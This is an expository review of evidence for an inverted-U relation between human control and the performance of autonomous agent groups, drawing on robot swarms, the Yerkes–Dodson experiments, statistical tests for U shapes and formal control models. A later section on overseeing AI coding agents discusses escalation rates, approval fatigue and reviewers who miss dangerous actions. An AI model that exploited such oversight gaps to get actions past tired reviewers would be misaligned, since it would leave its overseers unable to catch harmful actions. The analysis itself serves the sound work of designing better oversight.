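# How much human control is best for a group of autonomous agents: the evidence for an inverted-U pattern

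## What it means to supervise a group of agents, and what the inverted-U claim says

The inverted-U claim is a hypothesis about how much control a person should have over a group of agents (robots, computer programs or other people) that can also act without that person. It predicts that the group performs better as the person's influence grows from nothing to some level, and worse beyond that. In one search, described in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), an operator with three or four ground robots had thirty minutes to find sixteen objects at a test site in Brisbane, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin that stood for a survivor. In six missions, the operator could leave the robots to explore by themselves, nudge them towards a promising part of the course, or take over one robot at a time and drive it. In six others,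 the operator had to leave the steering to the robots, even when one of them got stuck.

### Supervisors, agent communities and kinds of control

The operator here is a supervisor, meaning the person, or in some studies the program, that watches a group of agents and can change what they do. The group is an agent community, meaning agents that act on their own and affect one another. Teams of robots, AI programs or office workers all fit this definition. A robot swarm is an extreme case. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe swarms as robots that follow local rules about their neighbours. Many small interactions produce flocking or spreading out, and no robot holds a plan for the whole. The Brisbane robots were more capable than that and bid against each other for tasks. Kolling and colleagues give three reasons for having a supervisor: a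 person can notice where the autonomy is failing, may have information the robots lack, and can tell them when the mission's goals change.

Supervisors control agents directly when they tell particular agents to take particular actions, as when the operator drives one robot up a ramp. They control agents indirectly when they change goals, rules or shared settings that all the agents follow in their own way. In a swarm, this can mean switching every robot from "spread out" to "gather", changing a parameter such as the preferred distance between neighbours, or placing a virtual marker that attracts any robot passing nearby. Steering a leader robot combines the two, because the supervisor commands the leader directly but influences the other robots only through their tendency to follow it.

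The two kinds of control require very different amounts of effort from the supervisor. Kolling and colleagues explain that the effort of commanding independent robots one by one grows in proportion to their number, and faster if the supervisor must also coordinate them. Drawing a search area on a map takes one action whether there are ten robots or a thousand. One person may therefore be unable to exercise full direct control over a large swarm.

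Supervision also differs in whether the system waits for the supervisor. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as "in the loop" if the process yields no decision without their contribution. A person "on the loop" can stop or redirect a process that runs by default. *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems* (2009) called this role "man on the loop" and contrasted it with micromanagement. Baum and Laux also distinguish three forms of being on the loop by their timing: the supervisor can watch live and step in at once, review the logs later and adjust future behaviour, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience.

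One person can hold both positions at once. The Brisbane operator was on the loop for steering but in the loop for reporting, because a find counted only after the operator had looked at the robot's image and submitted it. This applied even in the missions without steering, so under what Robinson and colleagues call robot autonomy, the operator had no influence over movement but still checked every reported find.

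### What "more influence" can mean

In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) define influence as the operator's ability to alter the robots' behaviour. They acknowledge that they can only use the term comparatively, to say that one way of interacting gives the operator more influence than another. Influence has no unit, so each study puts some measurable quantity on the horizontal axis instead, and there are at least five candidates.

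The most obvious measure of control is frequency, or the intervention rate, which is how often the supervisor acts on the group. Another is strength of authority, which is how far a command overrides what an agent would otherwise do. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated a swarm modelled on honeybees looking for a nest site, which an operator steers by placing beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts robots that are already exploring nearby. A strong one also sends robots out from the hub, and these ignore every site outside the beacon's radius. In one simulation, the operator used each kind of beacon in the same way, repeatedly trying to attract robots to a good site behind a ring of traps. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones. People also don't use all the authority they have. When the researchers let human participants place up to eight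 beacons at once, which allows about 67 a minute, the participants placed about 20 a minute.

Studies of AI agents often measure human control by the escalation rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that go to a person for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires and found that safety was highest when only some of the actions went to the reviewer. The escalation rate counts opportunities for influence, so it would be 100% even if the reviewer saw every action, approved them all and changed nothing.

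Human control could also be measured by the number of agents that the supervisor influences. This number is easy to confuse with the size of the group. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an inverted U for group size, but that finding is about how many AI agents to use, regardless of who supervises them.

Finally, timing can matter when everything else is equal. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed partly finished runs of AI agents and tried different actions from the same point. They found that stepping in can help at one moment and not at another, even when the risk of failure is the same. Swarms have a version of this problem called neglect benevolence, in which the group does better if the supervisor waits before giving the next command. A flock may break apart if it receives a new direction before it has closed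 up again. Kolling and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm settle. That finding doesn't separate timing from frequency, though, because an operator who waits longer also gives commands less often.

In a swarm, these quantities can move in opposite directions. *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off between span, the number of agents a person influences, and persistence, how long the influence lasts. A supervisor who reaches every agent at once can turn the group quickly, while one who reaches a single agent may need a long time or may never succeed. The paper estimates that a simulated flock of 100 takes about 7.5 seconds to turn 20 degrees if 70 agents respond to the person's signal, and about 14 seconds if only 40 do. Going from 70 agents to 40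 reduces the supervisor's span but increases the persistence, so whether the supervisor has less control depends on which of the two is used to measure it.

### What "better performance" can mean

The measure on the vertical axis also has to be chosen carefully, because the same increase in human influence can improve some outcomes and worsen others. In Brisbane the robots found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could steer and 81 when the operator could not. With steering, they also made their first find sooner, after an average of 2:24 minutes against 3:02. But the operators who were busy steering took longer to look at what the robots had found (1:43 against 1:08), and they rated the work higher on mental demand and effort. Robinson and colleagues counted two emergency stops with steering and three without, too few to show much about safety.

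Some of these differences are less reliable than they appear. There were only two operators, and each ran the steered mission first and then saw the same course again without steering, which probably made the second round of reviewing easier. Most of the difference in objects found comes from one pair of missions, in which the robots found fourteen objects with steering and seven without. A narrow gap on that course stopped the unassisted robots.

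Success can also rise while workload falls. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people in virtual reality used a sheepdog-like robot to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. With a joystick, which gave them continuous control of the robot, participants penned about 10 animals in 90 seconds. With four commands (flank left, flank right, drive, stop), they penned about 20, and their average workload rating fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick. The whole gain can't be credited to reduced control, because the commands came with software that worked out good herding positions, which joystick users had to do themselves.

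Performance can even stay level while workload changes. Brown and colleagues had people steer several simulated flocks. Participants kept about as many flocks on course when fewer agents responded to them and fewer were visible, but they found the work harder.

A peak on one measure therefore need not be a peak on another. Suppose an operator's first hour of steering brings in ten extra objects, the second six, the third three and the fourth one, and an hour of the operator's time costs as much as four objects are worth. The number of objects found rises throughout the four hours, but the value of the search after paying the operator peaks at two hours. A researcher would see an inverted U when measuring that net value, but not when counting the objects found in the same search.

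### Three propositions

Ashcraft and colleagues draw the claim as a curve of swarm performance against operator influence, with a "sweet spot" in the middle. The drawing is conceptual and contains no data. Swezey's *Some Research Issues Concerning Human Performance in Complex Systems* summarises the Yerkes–Dodson law, a curve of the same shape from psychology that relates performance to arousal.

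To see what the curve commits its supporters to, let *x* be the supervisor's influence on some chosen axis, from 0 (none) to 1 (full control), and let *P*(*x*) be the group's performance on some chosen measure. People who speak of a sweet spot usually mean three things at once:

1. Some influence beats none. For at least one level *x*, *P*(*x*) is greater than *P*(0).
2. Beyond a point, more influence hurts. There is a level *x*\* below 1 after which *P* falls.
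3. The best point can be known in advance. Someone can name it, at least roughly, before this group starts on this task.

If a group of agents performs better with some human control than with none, but worse with too much, then the best level, called an interior optimum, lies between none and full control. An inverted U is a slightly stronger claim, because performance must also rise steadily up to the peak and fall steadily after it. Knowing that either pattern holds isn't enough for a supervisor to locate the peak.

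The honeybee swarm shows that the evidence can be stronger for one of the three claims than for another. Left alone in simulation, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of runs. When people placed beacons in the same three environments, it did so in 65 of 108 trials, or 60%, which is decent evidence that some influence beats none. The evidence that more influence hurts is mixed. When the map on the screen was accurate, participants who could place one beacon at a time got the best site in 11 of 12 trials, while those who could place eight got it in 6 of 12. In four of those twelve high-influence trials, the swarm never settled on any site. When the map showed the wrong quality for most sites, participants with eight beacons did better, getting the best site in 11 of 12 trials, compared with 7 of 12 for those with one. With so few trials, neither difference is statistically significant on its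 own, but the interaction is, meaning that the effect of influence depended on the quality of the information.

The hardest part was knowing the best level of control in advance. Ashcraft and colleagues wrote software that limited how many robots a beacon could call out at a time, to keep the operator's influence at a suitable level. The limit raised success with simulated operators, but it did worst with real participants, succeeding in 18 of 36 trials, compared with 22 for one beacon and 25 for eight. The team had set the level too low, even though they had built the swarm, the interface and the limiter themselves.

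### The rival shapes

Performance might instead rise all the way to full control if the agents' own behaviour adds little and the supervisor has attention to spare. It might fall steadily as control increases if the agents already do the task about as well as possible and every command disturbs them. Or it might stay flat, because the supervisor's commands don't affect the outcome or because their benefits and harms cancel.

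Comparing only two levels of control cannot distinguish an inverted U from a curve that always rises or always falls. The Brisbane missions compared no steering with steering at the operator's discretion. Steering gave the better result, which fits a curve that always rises and the left half of an inverted U equally well. The herding experiment compared high-level commands with continuous control but had no condition in which the helper worked alone, so its result fits a curve that always falls and the right half of an inverted U equally well.

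The most serious alternative is that the best level of control changes with circumstances. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes work on moving swarms in which operators had to step in where there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but too much control lowered performance by keeping the automation from operating. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) ties the right level to the swarm's abilities. People over-rely on a swarm that has more freedom than its abilities justify, and too little freedom wastes those abilities. The right level also depends on trust, since people may reject automation that has more freedom than they are comfortable with.

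When the best level of control changes with conditions, averaging across those conditions can also make the level of control appear not to matter. In the honeybee experiment, the operator's level of influence had no significant effect when averaged over all three kinds of map. Yet it seems to have mattered a good deal, in one direction when the map was right and in the other when it was wrong.

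## The Yerkes–Dodson law and how an inverted U is tested

The Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology describes an inverted U, in which performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. It is named after an experiment that did not measure arousal. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) tested whether mice learn faster when they get a stronger electric shock for each mistake. They expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks began to injure the animals.

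### The 1908 experiment

Yerkes and Dodson trained forty dancing mice, a restless breed, to enter a white passage and avoid a black one, whichever side the white one was on. When a mouse started into the black passage, the experimenter gave it a shock through wires under its feet. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without an error. Yerkes and Dodson counted the tests before those three days, so a lower number meant faster learning. They varied the strength of the shock, and they made the choice easier or harder by changing how much the two passages differed in brightness.

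| Choice | Mice at each strength | Shock strength (units) and average number of tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 135: 82.5; 195: 65; 255: 50; 375: 55; 420: 42.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 125: more than 187; 300: 80; 500: 155 |
| Difficult | 2 | 135: 255; 195: 120; 255: 155; 375: 195 |

The mice learned the medium and difficult choices fastest at an intermediate shock. They learned the easy choice faster as the shock got stronger, up to the strongest one tested, except for a small reversal at 375 units that Yerkes and Dodson attributed to the small number of animals. Yerkes and Dodson suspected that even stronger shocks would slow learning, but they stopped at 420 units to avoid harming the mice. Since the strongest shock in the medium condition was about 500 units, learning of the easy choice might have peaked at a shock stronger than any they tried for it.

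The medium condition gives the clearest evidence of a peak. Every mouse that received the 300-unit shock learned faster than every mouse that received the 500-unit shock, and three of the four mice on the weakest shock hadn't learned the habit after twenty days. The averages in the other conditions are less reliable. In the easy condition, the four mice on the weakest shock needed 40, 70, 70 and 150 tests, according to Yerkes and Dodson's records. Without the slowest mouse, their average would be 60, better than the 65 at the next strength up. In the difficult condition, each average comes from two mice, one male and one female.

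The best shock also became weaker as the choice became harder, falling from 420 units (the strongest tried) for the easy choice to 300 for the medium one and 195 for the difficult one. Yerkes and Dodson made this one of their five conclusions, though they conceded that they might have missed the best strength for the medium choice because they tried only three. Their experiment therefore supports a task-dependent best level at least as strongly as it supports an inverted U.

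### How shocks became arousal

Teigen (2017), in *En artikkel for alle årstider*, retells a history he first published in 1994 as "Yerkes-Dodson: A law for all seasons". Psychologists had no concept of arousal in 1908. Donald Hebb introduced the idea in 1955, proposing that people deal with new information best at a moderate level of arousal. They are inattentive when arousal is too low and freeze when it is too high. Hebb didn't cite Yerkes and Dodson in support, but Hans Eysenck, who was working on a biological theory of personality in London, did. Eysenck's colleague P. L. Broadhurst called for a revival of the law after experiments on rats. Later writers combined Hebb's and Eysenck's ideas, credited the result to Yerkes and Dodson, and merged three curves with different peaks into one.

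It isn't quite clear when task difficulty dropped out of the law. Corbett (2013), in *Cold comfort firm*, describes how Broadhurst held rats under water for different lengths of time and measured how fast they then swam. Corbett says that Broadhurst took no account of difficulty, but Teigen describes experiments with easy and difficult tasks. Broadhurst's own statement of the law, which Corbett quotes, is that "optimum motivation for a learning task decreases with increasing difficulty", so difficulty was evidently still part of the law in 1957 and dropped out later. When Teigen checked the papers that cite his history, about nine in ten left out the fact that the law involves several curves, and many cited him as evidence that the law is true.

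Critics have attacked both the original data and the general law. Teigen reports that Bäumler re-analysed the 1908 results in 1994 and doubted that they supported the published conclusions. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, concludes that the law "has no basis in empirical fact" and that managers shouldn't use stress to raise performance. In his earlier paper, Corbett relied on a review by Muse, Harris and Feild of research on stress and job performance from 1975 to 2000. They found support for an inverted U in two papers, or 4% of their sample, and for a steady decline in performance as stress rises in 46%.

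That review is weaker evidence against the inverted U than it looks. Muse and her co-authors also found that common stress questionnaires don't measure boredom or having too little to do. A study that doesn't observe people at the low end of the curve can't detect a rise there, even if one exists. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* is more favourable to Yerkes and Dodson and lists later replications in cats, rats and people. "No basis" is therefore too strong, but replications of particular effects don't establish a general law of arousal. In *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, Hancock and Ganey (2003) argue that treating arousal as a single quantity has failed, and they consider the mouse experiment only marginally relevant to people working under stress.

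A vague inverted U is also very hard to refute. Teigen quotes Hancock's complaint that the curve "never saw a data set it could not explain". If performance rises with stress in one study, a defender can place that study to the left of the peak, and if performance falls in another, to the right.

### Two uses of the law in supervision

Someone who applies the Yerkes–Dodson law to a supervisor of robots or AI agents might be making a claim about the supervisor's workload or drawing an analogy between arousal and control.

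The workload claim is that supervisors with almost nothing to do stop paying attention, overloaded supervisors make mistakes, and moderately busy ones do best. Experiments on people who operate several vehicles test this directly. But even if the claim is right, there will be an inverted U in supervisor influence only if more influence means more work and the group's results depend on how well the supervisor copes. The first condition often fails. Participants in Brown and colleagues' flocking experiment found the work harder when fewer agents responded to them, so they had less influence but more to do. An overloaded supervisor might need more influence, such as a command that reaches all the agents at once.

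The analogy replaces arousal with human control on the axis. The mouse experiments provide no evidence for this substitution, because punishing a mouse for a wrong choice has little in common with giving a robot a command. An inverted U for control therefore needs its own mechanism. The supervisor's first interventions would have to fix problems that the agents can't fix themselves, later ones would have to add less, and the harm from disturbing the agents would have to grow until it exceeded the gain. The source of the harm may differ between groups. For instance, close monitoring might weaken an employee's own motivation, while a robot swarm may need time to regroup after each command.

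In the mouse experiments, the best shock strength fell as the task got harder, but there is no reason to assume that the best amount of human control does too. Operators of moving swarms, for example, had to step in on difficult terrain.

### Why a curved fit is not enough

Researchers usually look for an inverted U with a quadratic regression, which fits the curve *P*(*x*) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² to the data. Here *x* is again the supervisor's influence and *P*(*x*) is the group's performance. If *c* is negative, the curve bends downwards and peaks at *x* = −*b*/(2*c*). Many researchers report an inverted U when *c* is statistically significant and this peak lies within the range of their data.

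The following invented data show how this can go wrong. Seven swarms receive between zero and six commands a minute. The share of robots that reach the goal rises at first and then stays at 80%.

| Commands per minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that reach the goal (%) | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fitted quadratic curve (%) | 54 | 66 | 76 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 77 |

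The fitted curve is *P*(*x*) = 53.6 + 14.6*x* − 1.79*x*². Its squared term is significant (*p* = 0.018). The curve peaks at 4.1 commands a minute, well within the range of the data, and then falls by more than six percentage points. A researcher who trusted it would advise supervisors to stop at about four commands a minute, although no swarm did worse with five or six than with four.

The fall comes from the shape of a parabola, whose slope changes by the same amount at every step. In this example the slope drops by about 3.6 percentage points for each extra command a minute. The curve has to rise steeply to match the early gains and then flatten to match the later values of 80, but its slope keeps dropping, so it turns down. If the researcher leaves out the swarms with zero or one command a minute, every remaining value is 80 and the fall disappears.

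Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a published study of 188 workers, which reported that creativity peaks at moderate AI use. The workers rated their AI use on a seven-point scale, and their supervisors rated their creativity. About 38% of the AI ratings lay between one and two, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% lay between six and seven. When Simonsohn removed the workers with the lowest AI ratings, the apparent decline among heavy users disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

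### Tests that look for a fall

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. The slope of the quadratic curve at any level *x* is *b* + 2*cx*. For an inverted U, they require this slope to be significantly positive at the lowest level in the data and significantly negative at the highest. Equivalently, the test succeeds at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the peak lies entirely within the data range. The test usually fails when the peak is close to the edge of that range, because the data then contain too little evidence of what happens beyond the peak.

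In the 2007 working-paper version, Lind and Mehlum applied the test to the Kuznets curve, an inverted U between a country's income and its inequality, using 232 observations from 29 countries. The squared term had a convincing *t*-value of 2.89, but the downward slope at the highest income had a *t*-value of only 1.85. The inverted U therefore passed at the 5% level, but by a much smaller margin than the squared term suggested. They also found seven articles in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regression to identify a U or an inverted U. None had applied the test, although Lind and Mehlum thought most work of this kind was fairly reliable.

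Their test doesn't help with the invented swarms, though. The fitted slope is 14.6 at zero commands and −6.8 at six, and both are significant (for the fall, *p* = 0.039). The test allows for uncertainty about the coefficients but assumes that the researcher has chosen the right kind of curve. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) objects that Lind and Mehlum's test is valid only if the true relation is quadratic. In some of his simulations, the true relation was logarithmic and so never changed direction, but quadratic regression found a U shape every time.

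His alternative, *Two Lines* (2018), splits the data at a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values. An inverted U requires a significant positive slope in the first line and a significant negative slope in the second. The lines needn't meet, because they only measure the average slope on each side. The invented swarms can't pass this test, because any line through the higher levels is flat or rising. The study of AI and creativity also fails, with *p* = 0.81.

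Simonsohn sets the breakpoint with a procedure he calls Robin Hood, which gives the weaker line more statistical power and the stronger line less. An early version gave false positives about 20% of the time in an example from a reader, Yair Heller, where the data were noisier on one side than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Because the procedure picks the breakpoint to make the test more powerful, the breakpoint isn't an estimate of the best level. A supervisor who learned that a group had passed the two-lines test would know that more influence eventually hurts on average, but wouldn't know how much influence is best.

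### When the peak moves

A moderator is a third variable that changes the relation between the other two, as difficulty did for the mice. In *Thinking about U*, Haans, Pieters and He (2016) reviewed 110 articles from the *Strategic Management Journal* and found that researchers often confuse two of its possible effects. A moderator can move the peak to a higher or lower level, or it can make the curve steeper or flatter.

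To see the difference, let *z* be the moderator, for example the difficulty of the terrain, and add the terms *dxz* and *ex*²*z* to the quadratic curve. The peak is now at

*x*\* = −(*b* + *dz*) / (2(*c* + *ez*)).

If *e* is zero, the hump keeps its steepness and *z* only moves the peak. If *e* isn't zero, *z* also changes the steepness, and the peak stays in place only when *b* + *dz* and *c* + *ez* change in the same proportion. A significant *e* therefore doesn't show that the best level has moved. If *c* + *ez* becomes positive, the hump turns into a U and the middle becomes the worst level.

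If the peak moves, the supervisor should change how much they intervene, but if the curve only flattens, the best level stays the same and a wrong choice does less harm. In the honeybee experiment, the better number of beacons depended on the accuracy of the map, but comparing one beacon with eight isn't enough to tell whether accuracy moved a peak or turned the curve upside down.

### How many levels to compare

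The 1908 results show that comparing only two levels can be misleading. If Yerkes and Dodson had tried only 135 and 375 units on the difficult choice, they would have concluded that stronger shocks help, because the average fell from 255 tests to 195 tests. With only 195 and 375 units, they would have concluded the opposite, because the average rose from 120 tests to 195 tests.

Three levels are therefore the minimum, and the middle one has to beat both of the others by more than chance would explain. Three levels can still miss an inverted U if they are in the wrong places. A trial with 195, 255 and 375 units, for example, would have shown learning getting slower throughout. Three levels also can't test whether a quadratic is the right curve, because a quadratic can be fitted exactly to any three averages. A good experiment on supervision would compare at least four or five levels, including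 no influence and something close to full control, with enough groups at each level to distinguish a real fall from noise.

### When trouble prompts the intervention

Even a large data set with many levels can mislead if the supervisors chose how much to intervene. They usually step in when something is going wrong, so the missions with the most interventions also tend to be the ones that were going worst. Suppose that every intervention adds four points to a mission's score, and that a supervisor looks after missions of three kinds:

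| Mission | Score without help | Interventions | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs smoothly | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Meets minor trouble | 60 | 5 | 80 |
| Meets serious trouble | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The recorded scores form an inverted U with its peak at five interventions, even though every intervention helped. If a manager saw these records and capped interventions at five, the score of the missions in serious trouble would fall from 60 to 40. With enough missions, the data would pass both Lind and Mehlum's test and the two-lines test, because the recorded scores do rise and then fall. Neither test establishes whether the interventions caused the fall.

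A supervisor who gives up on hopeless missions and helps only promising ones creates the opposite bias, making intervention look more useful than it is. Researchers can try to correct for the difficulty of each mission, but this works only if their records include whatever the supervisor was reacting to, such as a robot hesitating on a video feed.

It is safer for researchers to set the level of influence themselves, ideally at random before the mission starts. Ashcraft and colleagues set the beacon limits in the honeybee experiment, so comparing results across those limits avoids this problem. Comparing results by how many beacons people actually placed would not avoid it, because participants may have placed more when the swarm was going astray. Zhang and colleagues' replays of AI agents' runs also avoid the problem, because every intervention started from the same point in the run.

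## Mathematical models of the best amount of control

Theorists have modelled at least three reasons why too much control could be worse than a moderate amount: the supervisor makes mistakes, a person who must approve too much gets tired, and subordinates lose initiative. These models show which assumptions are enough to produce a peak and where it would then lie, but they can't prove that real groups have one.

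### Blended judgement

Solow and Szmerekovsky (2006), in *The Role of Leadership*, treat control as a blend of the agent's judgement and the supervisor's. In the simplest version there is one agent, whose output is a number *x* with a best value of 0. It could be a robot's deviation from the ideal heading, in degrees. Let *x*(0) be the output the agent would choose alone and *x*(1) the output the supervisor thinks best. With an amount of control λ between 0 and 1, the agent produces

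*x*(λ) = (1 − λ)*x*(0) + λ*x*(1).

Performance is *P* = *qx*², where *x* is the error and *q* is a negative number. The highest possible performance is therefore 0, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

Suppose *q* = −1 and the robot would veer 4 degrees to the right on its own. The table compares a supervisor whose preferred heading is 1 degree too far left with one whose preferred heading is 1 degree too far right.

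| Control λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance if *x*(1) = −1 | −16 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Performance if *x*(1) = 1 | −16 | −11.6 | −7.8 | −4.8 | −2.6 | −1 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but only the first should use less than full control. The first supervisor's error is on the opposite side of the target from the robot's, so the two errors cancel at λ = 0.8, and full control does no better than λ = 0.6. The second supervisor's error is on the same side as the robot's, so every increase in control brings the robot closer to the target. Full control is therefore best, although the robot still doesn't reach the target.

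With one agent, therefore, a peak requires errors in opposite directions. It lies at

λ\* = |*x*(0)| / (|*x*(0)| + |*x*(1)|),

which is the agent's error as a share of the two errors combined. The worse the agent is compared with the supervisor, the more control the supervisor should have. If both err on the same side, whoever has the smaller error should decide alone. The value of *q* doesn't appear in the formula, so higher stakes make the curve steeper but leave the peak where it is.

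Limiting an agent's actions can have the same effect as averaging a supervisor's orders with the agent's preferences, and supervisors often set limits but rarely average. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes models in which a supervisor chooses the set of actions an agent may take. Under complete centralisation, that set contains only one action. Suppose the first supervisor allows any heading within *w* degrees of −1, and the robot takes the permitted heading closest to its own preference of 4, so that it steers at *w* − 1 degrees. A tolerance of 1 degree puts it exactly on target, as λ = 0.8 did, while a tolerance of 5 degrees lets it make its original mistake.

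For several agents, Solow and Szmerekovsky assume that the supervisor applies the same λ to all of them, because a distant leader such as a chief executive can't adjust control person by person. Performance becomes *P* = *x*ᵀ*Qx*, where *x* now lists all the outputs and the matrix *Q* sets the penalty for each error and for errors in combination. In the simplest case, *P* is minus the sum of the squared errors.

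Performance can now peak at partial control even when the robots and the supervisor err in the same direction. For example, two robots might veer 3 degrees and 1 degree to the right by themselves, while a supervisor's orders would send them 1 degree and 3 degrees to the right. Performance is −(9 + 1) = −10 with no control and −(1 + 9) = −10 with full control. At λ = 0.5, both robots are 2 degrees off and performance is −(4 + 4) = −8. Partial control does better because the robots' large error and the supervisor's large error affect different robots, and two moderate errors have a smaller sum of squares than one large and one small error.

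In the general case, *y* is the list of errors without control, *z* is the list with full control, and *y*·*z* is the sum of the products of matching errors. When *P* is minus the sum of the squared errors, an intermediate level of control is best exactly when *y*·*z* is smaller than both *y*·*y* and *z*·*z*. Large groups easily meet this condition if the agents' errors are unrelated to the supervisor's and neither set is biased in one direction, because the products then roughly cancel. If the agents' squared errors average *A* and the supervisor's average *S*, the best level of control is then close to *A*/(*A* + *S*).

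With *A* = 4 and *S* = 1, that again gives λ = 0.8. The average loss per agent is 4 with no control, 0.8 at the peak and 1 with full control. Performance therefore falls beyond the peak, but the fall is only a sixteenth of the rise before it, so a small experiment would probably miss it.

Oddly, in the single-agent version, a supervisor who knew that 0.8 was the best level of control would also know enough to order a heading of 0 and take full control. Solow and Szmerekovsky answer that leaders often don't know how outputs affect performance, for example in a new business, so they must find the right amount of control without knowing the right output. This is reasonable, but it also means there can be a peak that no one can identify beforehand.

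Solow and Szmerekovsky say that their equations aren't realistic and serve only to show that no control, partial control and full control can each be best. They suggest that little control suits university faculty, a great deal suits assembly lines, and an intermediate amount suits new product development. They did not measure performance in any of these settings, so these examples are conjectures.

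Solow and Szmerekovsky (2008) followed this with a larger model in *Factors that Affect the Optimal Amount of Central Control in Complex Systems*. They conjectured that four factors are key to the best amount of control, made each an adjustable parameter, and found the optimum for different combinations by algebra or simulation. They report a good match with the level of control in a wide range of existing systems, and add that the four factors aren't exhaustive. This match is modest support, because a system's actual level of control may not be the one at which it would perform best.

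A later model concerns whether any leader is better than none. Solow, Szmerekovsky and Krishnakumar (2021), in *An Evolutionary Justification of the Emergence of Leadership Using Mathematical Models*, imagine an early human community whose chance of survival falls with the sum of its members' squared errors. They distinguish what a leader wants people to do from what people actually do under that leader. In their main analysis, people's actions come from the same random distribution with or without a leader. A leader picked at random then improves the prospects of a viable group at most half the time. For a group with no chance of survival, such a leader can only help. Whether it is worth risking a leader who has influence but no better judgement therefore depends on how badly the group would do alone.

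### Limited attention

A supervisor with excellent judgement can still do harm by running out of attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which reviewers examine each request less carefully as requests pile up, until they approve by reflex. It also describes how the load grows with the number of agents. It distinguishes approval fatigue from automation bias, which can affect even a rested reviewer and in which people trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task.

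Turan put approval fatigue into a formula. His simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which he labelled 83 as dangerous: 31 to block and 52 to run only with approval. Software rules and an AI model score each action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

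*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th and 50% at the 50th, and from the 65th onwards catches only 20%.

| Reviewer capacity *C* | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
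|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With no escalation, every dangerous action would run. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the share of dangerous actions missed therefore falls from 100% to 42% as escalation increases, then rises to 57% at full escalation. Safety follows an inverted U, although full escalation is still much safer than none.

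For a reviewer who is fully reliable for only ten reviews, the safest rate is 64%, or 80 reviews. It is so far above capacity because a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is still better than no reviewer. The harm comes from harmless requests, which use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. Raising capacity from 10 to 50 reviews moves the safest rate by only eight percentage points, although it cuts the share of missed dangers from 56% to 22%.

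A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that *n* actions go to the reviewer, that *d* of them are dangerous, and that these are spread evenly through the queue. Let *R*(*n*) be the sum of the reviewer's catch probabilities over the *n* reviews. The expected number of catches is then

(*d*/*n*) × *R*(*n*).

If the risk scores were perfect, the first 83 actions sent for review would be the 83 dangerous ones, and each would add to the number caught. Every later request would be for a harmless action and would only dilute the reviewer's attention. The peak would be at 83 out of 125, or 66%, for all three capacities in the table.

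Turan's scores were far from perfect, but his peaks of 64% to 72% are close to this figure. The peaks may therefore reflect his test set, which he deliberately filled with hard cases, more than human attention. If only 1% of an agent's actions were dangerous, the peak would be at 1% with a perfect scorer, provided the reviewer was already tired by that point. The 64% figure is therefore not a suitable target for a real system.

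Turan also states that the inverted U follows directly from his fatigue formula, which he assumed and did not fit to real reviewers, so the curve's shape is less of a discovery than it looks. Field evidence is needed to show whether people's approval habits resemble the formula. His assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is certainly optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks.

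The danger labels are uncertain too. Turan assigned them himself, and when he had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels matched only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Attention can produce a peak even if reviewers never tire, because their time costs something. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), a person reviews an AI agent's work at a few chosen stages. The aim is to minimise

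*J*(*S*) = *L*(*S*) + the sum of *c*(*s*) over the reviewed stages,

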